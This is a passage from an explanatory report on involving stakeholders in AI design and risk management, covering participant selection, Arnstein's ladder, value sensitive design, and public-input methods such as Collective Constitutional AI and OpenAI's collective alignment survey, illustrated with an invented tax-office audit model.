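| Accurate filers | Indirect | Time, privacy, equal treatment | Include people from every income group |
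| Foster carers | Indirect | A high chance of a needless audit | Include, with reserved places |
| People who rely on public services | Indirect | The revenue that pays for them | Include |
| Next year's first-time filers | Indirect, future | The same as other filers | Leave out, because nobody can identify them yet; ask this year's first-time filers and review in a year |
| Deliberate tax evaders | Indirect | Penalties | Leave out, because the office could not justify helping them avoid detection; they keep their rights to privacy and appeal |

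### Choosing the people to ask

The organisation still has to choose people from each group, and every way of choosing them favours somebody. An open call is cheap and lets in people the organisation would never have thought of, but it also attracts those with spare time, strong opinions or a professional interest. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media and a survey exchange, and 30% of their "public" respondents worked in technology. They had no responses from remote rural communities or from people who could not read English. In the invented example, an open call would probably bring in accountants and people who were angry about a recent audit. Their views would be useful, but the office could not learn from them what most filers think.

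Organisations that represent a group can offer knowledge and trust that would take an outsider years to build. Most of the projects in Kim and colleagues' review found participants through such organisations. But the people who run or join an organisation may differ from those it speaks for. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) cites an official study of Model Cities, an American programme for poor neighbourhoods, in which the residents who took part came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement to the city's plans was poor evidence of what unemployed or younger residents wanted. Relying on personal contacts can make this worse. One researcher told Kim and colleagues that if you stay close to home, "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". But approaching strangers often fails. Another researcher described a colleague who emailed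 dozens of local nonprofits without finding a partner.

In random selection with quotas, neither the organisation nor volunteers choose who is invited. The organisation draws names by lot and sets quotas so that the group matches the population in, say, age, sex and income. This is the best of the four methods for estimating what people in general think, although those who accept an invitation may still differ from those who decline. It often misses small groups. If the invented office drew 100 names at random from its 10,000 filers, there would be a 55% chance of getting no foster carers, and quotas for age or income would not fix that.

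Oversampling fixes this by giving the most exposed groups more places than their share of the population. The office could reserve 10 of the 100 places for foster carers, who make up 0.6% of filers. But it would then have to be careful with totals. If all ten foster carers and 45 of the other 90 members objected to the model, 55% of the panel would be against it. Weighted to match the population, the figure would be just over 50%. Oversampling also requires knowing in advance who is most exposed, and it puts the greatest demands on people who may already be overburdened.

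The methods work better together. The hypothetical office could fill most places by lot, reserve some for the groups its list marks as exposed, and find those people through organisations they trust. An open call for written comments would help reach anyone the list missed. The office should report the reserved group's views separately, because these members are there to explain a harm that others have not experienced, and averaging everyone's views together would hide theirs again.

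### How much power participants have

People can take part in a process without having any influence over the decision. Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, ranked its forms on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result. She called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The examples in the right-hand column come from the invented tax office.

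| Rung | What participants can do | In the tax office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to the organisation's plan | A filers' board endorses a finished model |
| 2. Therapy | Have their attitudes "cured" | A workshop helps filers feel calmer about audits |
| 3. Informing | Learn what will happen | A leaflet explains the model |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | The office surveys filers |
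| 5. Placation | Advise, or hold a few seats | Two filers join a board of nine officials |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | Filers and officials must agree on a limit for unequal audit rates |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold a majority or a veto | Filers hold most of the seats that set the limit |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | A filers' body manages audit selection |

The large step is from placation to partnership, because in a partnership the organisation can no longer overrule participants on its own. In Philadelphia, residents rejected the weak advisory role in the city's Model Cities application and wrote their own version. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for staff and expenses, and the right to hold back any plan until the two sides had settled their differences. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities in the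 programme shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those cities they did so only after residents made angry demands.

Consultation can still change a decision. Planners in Denver saw that local stores overcharged poor residents and assumed that the residents needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that those stores also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But nothing obliged the planners to listen. The American Civil Liberties Union similarly complained that NIST's draft created no obligation to listen to the people consulted.

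The top of the ladder should not be the goal for every decision. Arnstein calls the ladder a simplification, since neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc. She also takes seriously the arguments that community control costs more, splits up public services and can put opportunists in charge. If filers ran a tax office, some of those in charge would be evading tax, and the public that depends on the revenue would have no vote. Partnership on a few important choices seems more defensible. Filers could share the decision on how unequal audit rates may be, while the office kept control of individual audits and only informed people about technical matters. Before people agree to take part, the office should tell them which decisions they would share.

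### Whom AI developers actually involve

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the official advice with commercial practice. They first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the United Nations, governments and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to spread decision power more evenly, and the same number recommended it to understand the setting in which a system will work. Twenty-two gave anticipating risks as a reason, 16 mentioned public understanding and trust, and 15 mentioned public scrutiny.

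Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Some 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in developing it. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but 11% had involved such people. By contrast, 58% had involved typical users.

The study's more detailed figures show whether the practitioners who expected an effect on a group had involved that group. Of the 37 who expected their system to affect the public, 3 had involved the public, and of the 42 who expected an effect on non-users, 6 had involved non-users. Kallina and colleagues found no significant difference in involvement between these practitioners and those who expected no effect, but with so few cases of involvement, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The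 survey is stronger evidence that involvement was rare than that expected harm did not influence it.

The practitioners' reasons for involving stakeholders were mainly commercial. The most common were to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%), to make the system easier to use (48%) and to fit customers' expectations (41%). Fewer wanted to meet legal requirements (28%), increase public trust (14%) or give some control to the people the system affects (11%). The development team (44%), senior executives (35%) or the legal team (35%) most often decided whom to involve, and people responsible for ethics seldom did (14%).

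Involvement also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after developers have decided what the system is for. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement happened at later stages. None had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or the non-users it would affect, although three had used outside views to check an objective that management had already set. In the invented tax office, this would mean asking filers whether the audit letter was clear after the office had bought the model, when their answers might improve the letter but could hardly affect who received it.

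Some of the interviewees wanted to do more. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and found that management cared only about bad publicity. Better guidance alone therefore seems less likely to close the gap. Kallina and colleagues favour legal pressure, but it would have to be specific. In regulated industries, 59% of practitioners had involved their legal team, against 29% elsewhere. They were also more likely to have involved affected non-users (17% against 5%), but this difference was too uncertain to rely on.

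The sample has clear limits. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and relied on them to describe their own experience accurately. Of all 130, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe and about three-quarters had worked on AI for three years or less. Junior staff may not know whom their colleagues consulted, which would make involvement look rarer than it was. But the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement and so probably attracted people interested in it, which would make involvement look more common than it was. The percentages could be quite different for the industry as a whole, but either gap would have to shrink a great deal before practice matched the guidance.

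### Whether organisations can afford it

One objection to broad participation is that it takes too much money and time. Researchers told Kim and colleagues that they had to find money for their partners as well as themselves, and that meetings, trials and approvals took a lot of time. One regretted leaving out a group of stakeholders, but said including them could have added years to the study. Kallina and colleagues accept that involving everyone a system affects is rarely feasible. A company that sells one product in many countries also has a reason to avoid local consultation, because each community may want something different.

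These costs are real, but an organisation can limit them by scaling its effort to the stakes, which depend on how many people the system affects, how badly it affects them, whether they can refuse it and whether anyone can undo the harm. The invented tax office has a strong reason to consult filers, because they cannot opt out. If a needless audit takes a filer 40 hours, the model's 700 needless audits take 28,000 hours of filers' time a year. A panel of 40 filers meeting for two eight-hour days would take 640 hours, or about 2% of that. The panel would also need staff and money for expenses, but the comparison shows how easily an organisation can overlook burdens that fall on other people.

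Scaling has the same weakness as HUDERIA's first analysis, because staff estimate the stakes before consulting anyone. Holding a few early conversations with people from the most exposed groups, even when a system looks harmless, would partly fix this. The researcher who regretted leaving out a group told Kim and colleagues that a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That is surely right when the aim is to discover a harm, because a single foster carer could explain the problem with the allowances. But the office could not learn from a handful of conversations how many filers shared a view, so it would need a larger and more carefully chosen group before it set a limit on unequal audit rates.

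## Finding values during design with value sensitive design

After an organisation has chosen whom to ask, it has to find out what those people value early enough to change the system. Value sensitive design is probably the most widely used method for this. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington began developing it in the mid-1990s, and researchers have since applied it to web browsers, pacemakers, drones and chatbots.

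### Three kinds of investigation

Value sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017, *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*). The conceptual investigation is mostly desk work. The team lists the direct and indirect stakeholders, works out how the system could help or harm each group, and identifies the value behind each benefit or harm. It then writes a working definition of a few sentences for each important value and notes which values may conflict.

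An empirical investigation tests these ideas on people, through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. It may reveal values that the team had missed or defined badly. In a technical investigation, the team studies how an existing system's features help or hinder a value, or designs new features that support it.

Early work on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows how one investigation can inform another. Friedman's group began by asking what informed consent means online. They concluded that users must receive the relevant information, understand it, be competent to decide, choose freely and have a way to agree or refuse. They then examined the browsers of 1995 to 1999 and found that, despite the industry's efforts, they did not meet these criteria. Next, the group built an add-on for the Mozilla browser that told users about cookies and let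 them manage each one as it arrived.

In a related study, the researchers asked people to draw a "secure connection". One drawing showed encrypted information in transit, and another showed a protected box around a place on the web. A browser could therefore correctly indicate that a connection was secure while some users misunderstood what was protected.

A team can start from a value, a technology or a setting, and carry out the investigations in any order. But it should repeat them, because each may overturn something the team settled earlier.

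### Methods for eliciting values

Value elicitation is a structured way of finding out which values people hold and what those values mean to them in a given setting. Some methods start with the designers. Value source analysis, for example, distinguishes between the values a project has officially adopted, its designers' personal values and its stakeholders' values. Friedman and colleagues give the example of UrbanSim, a simulation that helps planners compare land-use and transport policies. Its designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed to treating other aims, such as economic development, even-handedly. The team scheduled regular design reviews to make sure the project kept that commitment. In the invented tax office, a data scientist might believe that the rich pay too little tax. If she recorded this as her own view, her colleagues could notice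 when it began to influence which past audits she used to train the model.

Value scenarios are short stories about what happens when many people use a system for a long time. In one, a father secretly installs an app on his teenage son's phone after a colleague tells him that any parent who doesn't monitor their children is negligent. He learns a lot about his son's best friend, whose parents never agreed to this. Then the son finds out, throws the phone away and stops confiding in him. A risk assessment that considered only hackers and data leaks would miss all of this, because the app works as intended.

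Stakeholders can write scenarios too. When researchers asked homeless young people how a phone could keep someone like them safe, one wrote about recording police harassment. Another thought that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking would deter dangerous drivers. A third wrote that phones don't keep people safe, because someone who reports a crime may be beaten for it later. A designer who assumed that an emergency button would protect everyone could learn from his answer that it might put some users in danger.

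In a value-oriented interview, the researcher asks whether a particular feature is "all right or not all right", and then why. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking about concrete situations rather than questions such as "what is privacy?", since people often can't describe the concepts they reason with. In their hypothetical example, an elderly woman doesn't mind if a video system tells her family that she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asking "why?" again reveals that she might have a new friend and considers it none of their business. Interviewers can also describe two people with opposite views and ask which one the interviewee agrees with, or vary one detail at a time. In a study of online public records, for example, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, by city, by home address and by name.

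The researchers then sort the answers into categories using a coding manual, which gives each category a label, a definition and usually up to three sample answers. Friedman's group wrote a 36-page manual for a study of cameras in a public plaza. It separated objections based on privacy from those based on property, such as the feeling that a person's image belongs to them. The distinction is useful for risk work because the two objections may need different remedies. Blurring faces could satisfy someone who wants to be anonymous, but perhaps not someone who thinks nobody should use her image without asking.

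Envisioning Cards are a quicker tool. The pack has 32 cards on four themes: stakeholders, time, values and how widely a technology spreads. Each card has a picture on one side and a short activity on the other. A card about reuse might lead the invented office's team to ask what would happen if the welfare agency borrowed its model. The cards are cheap and suit a first workshop, but participants can only raise issues they can imagine.

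Prototypes let people react to something they can see or handle. In a study of security for implanted heart devices, researchers showed patients rough models of several ways to store a password for medical staff, including a bracelet, a visible tattoo and a tattoo that appeared only under ultraviolet light. The patients' objections helped the team rule out some options through a procedure called value dams and flows. Researchers can also test a working system in its real setting. When Friedman's group showed live video of a plaza to people in windowless offices, the view seemed to benefit the office workers, but it raised privacy and security concerns for the people walking past, especially women. A test involving only the office workers would probably have missed those concerns.

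### Privacy in the invented tax office

Suppose an interviewer for the invented office asks a filer whether it would be all right or not all right if the audit model could read her bank statements. She says it would not. Asked why, she says the office would see payments to her therapist. The interviewer points out that only a computer would read them, and she replies that she told the clinic about her health, not the tax office. When the interviewer varies the detail, she says she would accept the model seeing the total paid into her account each year, but not a list of where her money went.

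After several such interviews, part of the office's coding manual might look like this. The answers are invented too.

| Category | Definition | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: private content | Objects to the office learning about parts of life that have nothing to do with tax | "They'd see I pay a therapist" |
| Privacy: unexpected use | Objects to a use she did not foresee when she gave the information | "I told the clinic, not the tax office" |
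| Privacy: control | Wants to know or decide which records the office sees | "I'd show them if they asked me first" |
| Equal treatment | Objects to the office checking some people more closely than others | "Do they read rich people's statements too?" |

The last answer is about bank statements, but it isn't a complaint about privacy, and a stricter limit on data would not address it. From the other three answers, the team could write a working definition of privacy: the office learns only what it needs to work out a filer's tax, and the filer can find out which records it used. The office originally required that the model use no data except the return itself. That was stricter about yearly totals than this filer wanted, and it gave her no way to find out what the office had used.

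Interviews with foster carers, whose allowances the invented model misclassifies as undeclared income, would complicate the definition. One carer says she would be glad for the office to check the fostering agency's records, because they would clear her. The team can now identify a tension between privacy and equal treatment, because the records that would let the office treat carers like everyone else also describe the children in their care. Those children were not on the office's list of stakeholders, so the team has to return to its conceptual work and add them.

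Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat such a tension as a limit on the possible designs, and usually not as a choice between the two values. The office could ask each carer for permission to consult the agency. But consent has to be voluntary, and a carer who faces a 50% chance of an audit if she refuses is hardly free to say no.

Another option is to change the tax form. Friedman and colleagues recommend designing an organisation's rules and practices together with its technology. A separate line for foster allowances would let the model identify them from the return alone. The office would still learn who fosters, but it would not see the children's records. It could then show carers a draft of the form and ask whether they found this acceptable, which would start another round of investigation.

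### What machine learning changes

In conventional software, somebody writes each rule, so the invented office could find and delete the rule that flagged foster allowances. A machine learning model derives patterns from past cases, and a harmful pattern may be one that nobody intended or noticed. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) illustrates the problem with its own imaginary tax department, which trains a neural network to flag returns for scrutiny.

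The department wants the network to be free from bias, so it excludes ethnicity from the data. Postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, so it may have to exclude those as well. The network could still pick up bias from officials' past decisions or from an unrepresentative set of cases. Even if the department dealt with all of this, the network might combine the remaining variables in a way that amounted to a biased rule. Nobody would have written that rule, and it might be impossible to detect by inspecting the network.

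A system may also change after release. If filers discovered that round numbers attracted audits, they would stop using them, and a model that the invented office retrained every year would learn a different pattern. Interviews held before the launch would not have covered the new pattern. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that a system which keeps learning can lose the values its designers tried to build in.

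They propose adding principles specific to AI, such as testing in small steps, guarding against people who game the system and giving explanations that suit the recipient. They would also extend the investigations over the system's whole life, so that designers keep watching for unintended effects and redesign the system when they find them. The work would run through four repeating phases: studying the context, identifying values, formulating requirements and testing prototypes.

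Their third change is to separate the values a system should promote from those it must respect. A team tries to satisfy promoted values as far as possible within the limits set by respected values, which every acceptable design must meet. If the invented office promotes revenue and respects privacy, it can choose whichever model recovers the most tax without exceeding the privacy limit. Umbrello and van de Poel take promoted values from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and respected values from an EU expert group's list of autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, adding others that emerge from the setting. These are sensible starting points, but somebody still has to decide whether equal treatment is a value to promote or to respect, and that decision could affect filers more than anything the team does afterwards.

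Umbrello and van de Poel apply their process to Corona Datenspende, a German app that let people donate health data to help track COVID-19. The app was voluntary, but employers or transport companies might have begun to require it. In the Netherlands, 60 scientists and other experts warned that a tracing app could make people feel safe enough to stop keeping their distance and spread the virus. Designers could not find either risk by checking the software, so Umbrello and van de Poel recommend trials of increasing size, much like those for new drugs. This is good advice, but they worked through the example on paper after the app's release, so it doesn't show whether their process would have produced a better app.

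### A clearer process for AI projects

*Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied at least part of the original method to AI. Thirty-four included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds of investigation, but only one reported repeating any of them. Few explained how they identified stakeholders. Many reported translating values into design requirements but didn't describe how, and one noted that more than one translation is usually possible. Researchers followed much the same procedure whatever type of AI they were studying, and only one study mentioned generative AI.

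Cociancig and Heuer want to keep value sensitive design and add the steps it lacks. Researchers would begin by examining their own values, perhaps with Envisioning Cards, and publishing the results. They would normally do the conceptual work first, use an established procedure to find stakeholders, and consult lists of values drawn up for their sector. To check how they had translated values into requirements, they would compare their design with a similar system or show mock-ups to the people concerned.

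For a psychotherapy chatbot, the team would identify stakeholders in a workshop, interview users about their values, and hold focus groups with psychotherapists. The psychotherapists would consider features such as data storage and how the chatbot responds to emotion, which might conflict with what users asked for. The team would build a prototype, compare it with an existing chatbot, revise it, and repeat the process.

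This would make projects easier to follow and criticise. It seems less likely to fix the lack of repetition, which probably stems more from limited time and money than from unclear instructions. The chatbot project is also only an outline. And because the review left out studies that had modified value sensitive design, it can't show whether extensions such as Umbrello and van de Poel's improve on the original.

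### Which values, and whose

Value sensitive design is not based on a particular ethical theory. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, address the criticism that it therefore cannot distinguish genuine moral values from stakeholders' preferences. For instance, the method's interviews could not show that a majority's wish to target immigrants for audits was unjust. Critics also say the method invites the naturalistic fallacy, drawing conclusions about what ought to be from facts about what is.

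According to Cociancig and Heuer, Friedman and Hendry reply that moral philosophers disagree and that a method without a fixed theory can adapt to more settings. Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to add a theory themselves, preferably a mid-level one, which is more specific than a general principle such as "maximise welfare" but still covers many cases. In similar work, one researcher has based the design of healthcare robots on care ethics, and others have applied a theory of meaningful human control to automated driving. That theory requires that a vehicle respond to relevant human reasons and that people can trace its actions to a responsible person. *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap* presents design experts' views on Capability Sensitive Design, which combines value sensitive design with the idea that justice depends on what people are really able to do and be.

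Cociancig and Heuer think that, in practice, adding a theory only replaces one list of values with another, ranked by priority. That may be true of designers' daily work, but a theory also gives reasons that people can dispute. An immigrant who faced extra audits could ask how the office's theory justified them. If the office reported only that most filers approved, she would have no reasoning to dispute. The office would still have to defend its choice of theory.

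Designers may also mistake their own values for everyone's. Friedman and a colleague listed values that technology often affects, and the list now has 13 entries, including privacy, trust and calmness. Friedman and colleagues accept that such a list is incomplete and can lead people to favour its values over others that matter just as much. Studies can also cover the listed values unevenly. Of the 37 AI studies, 17 dealt with autonomy and 15 with privacy, but none dealt with universal usability, which would matter to a filer who could not read the tax office's letters.

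Asking people without a list avoids some of this, but Umbrello and van de Poel point out that stakeholders can fail to mention important values. It therefore seems best to ask open questions first and then use a list to check for gaps. Designers who publish their own values make it easier for others to spot bias, but this gives nobody else any say. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, acknowledge that the method has not directly addressed power, and that many projects assumed existing policies and laws would support doing the right thing. A team could use every technique described here and still be free to ignore what it heard, in which case the process would rank no higher than consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

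### Whether an artefact can contain values

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, argue that designers can't embed values in AI. In their view, values are what people consider important, and people reinterpret them over time, so code can't contain a value. They discuss an experiment in which a social network showed an advertisement for science and engineering jobs to fewer women than men, although it was meant to be gender-neutral. Young women were more expensive to reach because advertisers of consumer products bid more for their attention, and the system tried to keep costs down. The bias came from the combination of the software, the auction and the advertisers' habits, so someone who looked for bias only in the code could miss the cause.

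One reply is van de Poel's distinction between the values embedded in a design and the values it realises in use, which may differ if people use it in ways its designers did not foresee. Johnson and Verdicchio find this distinction unclear because it still seems to locate some values in the code. Defenders can also point out that value sensitive design has always treated people and technology as shaping each other, and asks designers to consider laws and working practices as well as software. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against the word "embed" than against the method.

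It still matters in practice for risk management. The invented office could remove every reference to income group from its model and continue to give lower-income filers more needless audits, perhaps because they could not afford advisers to fill in their forms. To find out whether it was treating people equally, the office would have to check who was audited.

### How much evidence there is

There is little evidence that value sensitive design improves outcomes. At first, its supporters mainly had to prove that it was possible, because many people claimed that designers could not deal with values explicitly. A finished project such as the cookie add-on therefore counted as a success. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues accept that the questions now are how to do it well and what effects it has. They suggest testing whether stakeholders find its results more acceptable than those of standard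 design, or whether it succeeds where standard design has failed. They also want a collection of failed projects, since published case studies usually describe successes.

Researchers have seldom reported carrying out the full method. *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) examined 219 papers from 1996 to 2016 and found only 17 that used all three investigations to develop a technology. Four of the 17 reported repeating investigations, and three described a specific or reproducible way of finding stakeholders. Seven explicitly recognised that values might conflict, but only one used a structured method to deal with such conflicts. Some teams may have done more than they wrote down. Both this review and Cociancig and Heuer's count the steps that researchers reported and do not measure whether the people affected were better off.

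A fairer test would compare similar projects with and without the method. The invented office could give two teams the same data and budget, have only one use value sensitive design, and compare their models on revenue, needless audits in each group of filers, and filers' opinions. One trial would prove little, since one team might be more skilful, but a series of trials would be much better evidence than another case study.

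Eliciting values may also fail to change what designers do. Bednar, in a doctoral dissertation on ethical perspectives in technology design, found that participants who had analysed an IT product largely ignored their own written criticisms and remained optimistic about the technology. Better interviews would not have helped, because the participants had already identified the problems. Before putting the model into use, the invented office might do better to have someone outside the design team check what had been done about each objection.

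## Asking the public through surveys and deliberation

The invented tax office can learn from an interview what privacy means to one filer, but not how many of the other 9,999 share her view or what they would give up for privacy. To find that out, the office has to question hundreds or thousands of people, with much less freedom than an interviewer has to keep asking why. The methods differ in how much time they take from each person and in whether people answer alone or after hearing from others.

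### What each method measures

| Method | What people do | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating survey | Score or rank values | How widely people hold a view | What they would give up for it |
| Choice experiment | Choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways | The rate at which people trade one thing for another | Their reasons |
| Participatory value evaluation | Assemble a package of policies within a budget | What people would fund when they can't have everything | Policies that are not on the menu |
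| Citizens' assembly | Hear evidence and discuss it, after selection by lot | What people conclude once they know more | What everyone else thinks |
| Online statement platform | Write statements and vote on other people's | Which views opposing groups share | The reasoning behind the votes |

Rating surveys are cheap to run, but respondents can give every value the top rating. The question format also affects how groups compare. In the American survey of 12 values, AI practitioners chose fairness more often than the public did but rated it lower.

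In a choice experiment, people choose between options that require a trade-off. Suppose the invented office describes two programmes to filers. One audits 1,000 returns, catches 300 serious errors and bothers 700 accurate filers. The other audits 500, catches 200 errors and bothers 300 accurate filers. The larger programme catches 100 more errors but makes 400 more needless audits, so if filers split evenly between the two, the median filer treats catching one error as worth about four needless audits. Researchers ask many such questions with different numbers and estimate this trade-off rate statistically.

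The office could use that rate instead of the severity scores it had to make up earlier. Under random selection, missed errors and needless audits are equally large risks if one missed error counts as much as about 2.7 needless audits, so at a rate of four, missed errors would be the bigger risk. But filers would also split evenly if half would accept ten needless audits per error and the other half would accept none. The office would then still have to combine their answers into one decision.

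Participatory value evaluation, which Dutch researchers developed for public spending decisions, asks people to choose as if they were in government. The invented tax office might have spare staff time equal to 200 audits. It could offer a clearer tax form (which takes as much time as 50 audits), a telephone line for first-time filers (100), random audits to find errors the model misses (100) and a human check on every case the model selects (150). Each participant sees the expected effects and chooses a package that fits within the 200. However, the office chooses the options and forecasts their effects, so participants can't choose to have no model unless the office includes that option.

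Members of a citizens' assembly can dispute how researchers have framed a problem, instead of only contributing views within that frame. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* makes this the main argument for discussion. The drawback is that deliberation takes time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how American patients, doctors and advocates helped to remake the formula that allocates donated kidneys. Patients and doctors widely praised the new formula, which weighs ten factors, but the process took 20 years. Assemblies are much quicker, but they still favour people who can spare days to attend.

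The political scientist James Fishkin describes the underlying problem as a trilemma, because it is hard to include many people, count them equally and have them think carefully all at once. A national vote achieves the first two aims, and a small assembly achieves the last two. Online platforms such as Polis are meant to get closer to all three. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own, while software groups people who vote alike. Thousands can take part, but they react to separate statements and don't have to answer one another's arguments.

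### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to write principles for training a language model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of such principles. During training, a model picks which of two possible answers better fits the principles, and its choices shape how the finished model behaves. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing list from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes what happened when the public supplied the principles instead.

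The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They wrote the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

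Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant ideas. They also removed requests that could not be met through a constitution, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This made sense for training a model, but a risk manager should keep such requests because they may require a different kind of control.

To choose among the remaining statements, the team calculated each one's "group-aware consensus". The software had divided participants into two opinion groups, so the score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other:

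Consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 1,000 people vote in the invented tax office's exercise, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. The statement "The office may read any bank statement" is supported by 90% of group A and 30% of group B. "The office must tell filers which records it used" is supported by 70% of each group. The first statement has more support overall, at 78% against 70%, but a lower consensus score, at 0.27 against 0.49. The formula therefore favours the statement that neither group strongly opposes.

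Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest accepted score was about 0.72, so at least about 72% of each group agreed with every accepted statement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is weaker for large minorities, which the formula protects, than for small ones. For example, a random sample of 1,000 of the invented office's filers would include about six foster carers, far too few for the software to identify as a group.

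The researchers then rewrote the statements as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They changed as little as they could, but the rewriting still altered the meaning. Someone can want an AI to be respectful without wanting it to prefer the most respectful answer, which might be less frank.

Researchers trained one model on a constitution based on public input and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than prohibit bad behaviour. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well in language and mathematics. People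 who talked to both models noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

The models did differ on some contentious questions. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model gave the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the public's model declined more often when asked for political opinions. As a result, its answers resembled those of every American political group less, by two to three percentage points. This fits the participants' request for an impartial assistant rather than one that shared their politics.

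Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, a task they thought would need much more human input.

### OpenAI's survey and what it changed

OpenAI asked people about examples instead of rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

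Participants agreed with that model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the document because, as OpenAI points out, earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranking model, and many of the rules can be interpreted in several ways.

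Researchers and a second AI process turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the main results:

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Adopted as a clearer rule, which applies whatever the topic or politician | The old wording left room for doubt |
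| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and safeguards |

OpenAI accepted the change that clarified an existing rule but not the proposals that would have allowed more. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that the company kept the final decision. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, although OpenAI did publish its reasons, which no outcome in the NIST framework requires.

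OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is defensible. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a single persuasive letter to a single voter looks harmless. They never had to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different letter to each of ten million voters. OpenAI could have described this problem to participants and asked them again, but it did not check its final proposals with them. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibits using its products to write individualised campaign messages.

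A more basic criticism is that the company chose the topic, the examples and the participants. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed an earlier OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. They found that it rested on several shared but largely unspoken assumptions, and suggested that better forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry.

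OpenAI continued this work in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published the criteria that the survey's participants had used to judge answers. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. They often wanted incompatible things. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, and another was to explain the Islamic context.

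Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the criteria predicted what people would choose. They scored new answers against the criteria and asked 982 people, some of whom had taken part before, to rank them. Given a pair of answers, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Part of the gap arises because people disagree, so no single score could predict everyone's choices. These criteria concerned one particular request, and a general value such as "be respectful" would presumably predict choices even less well.

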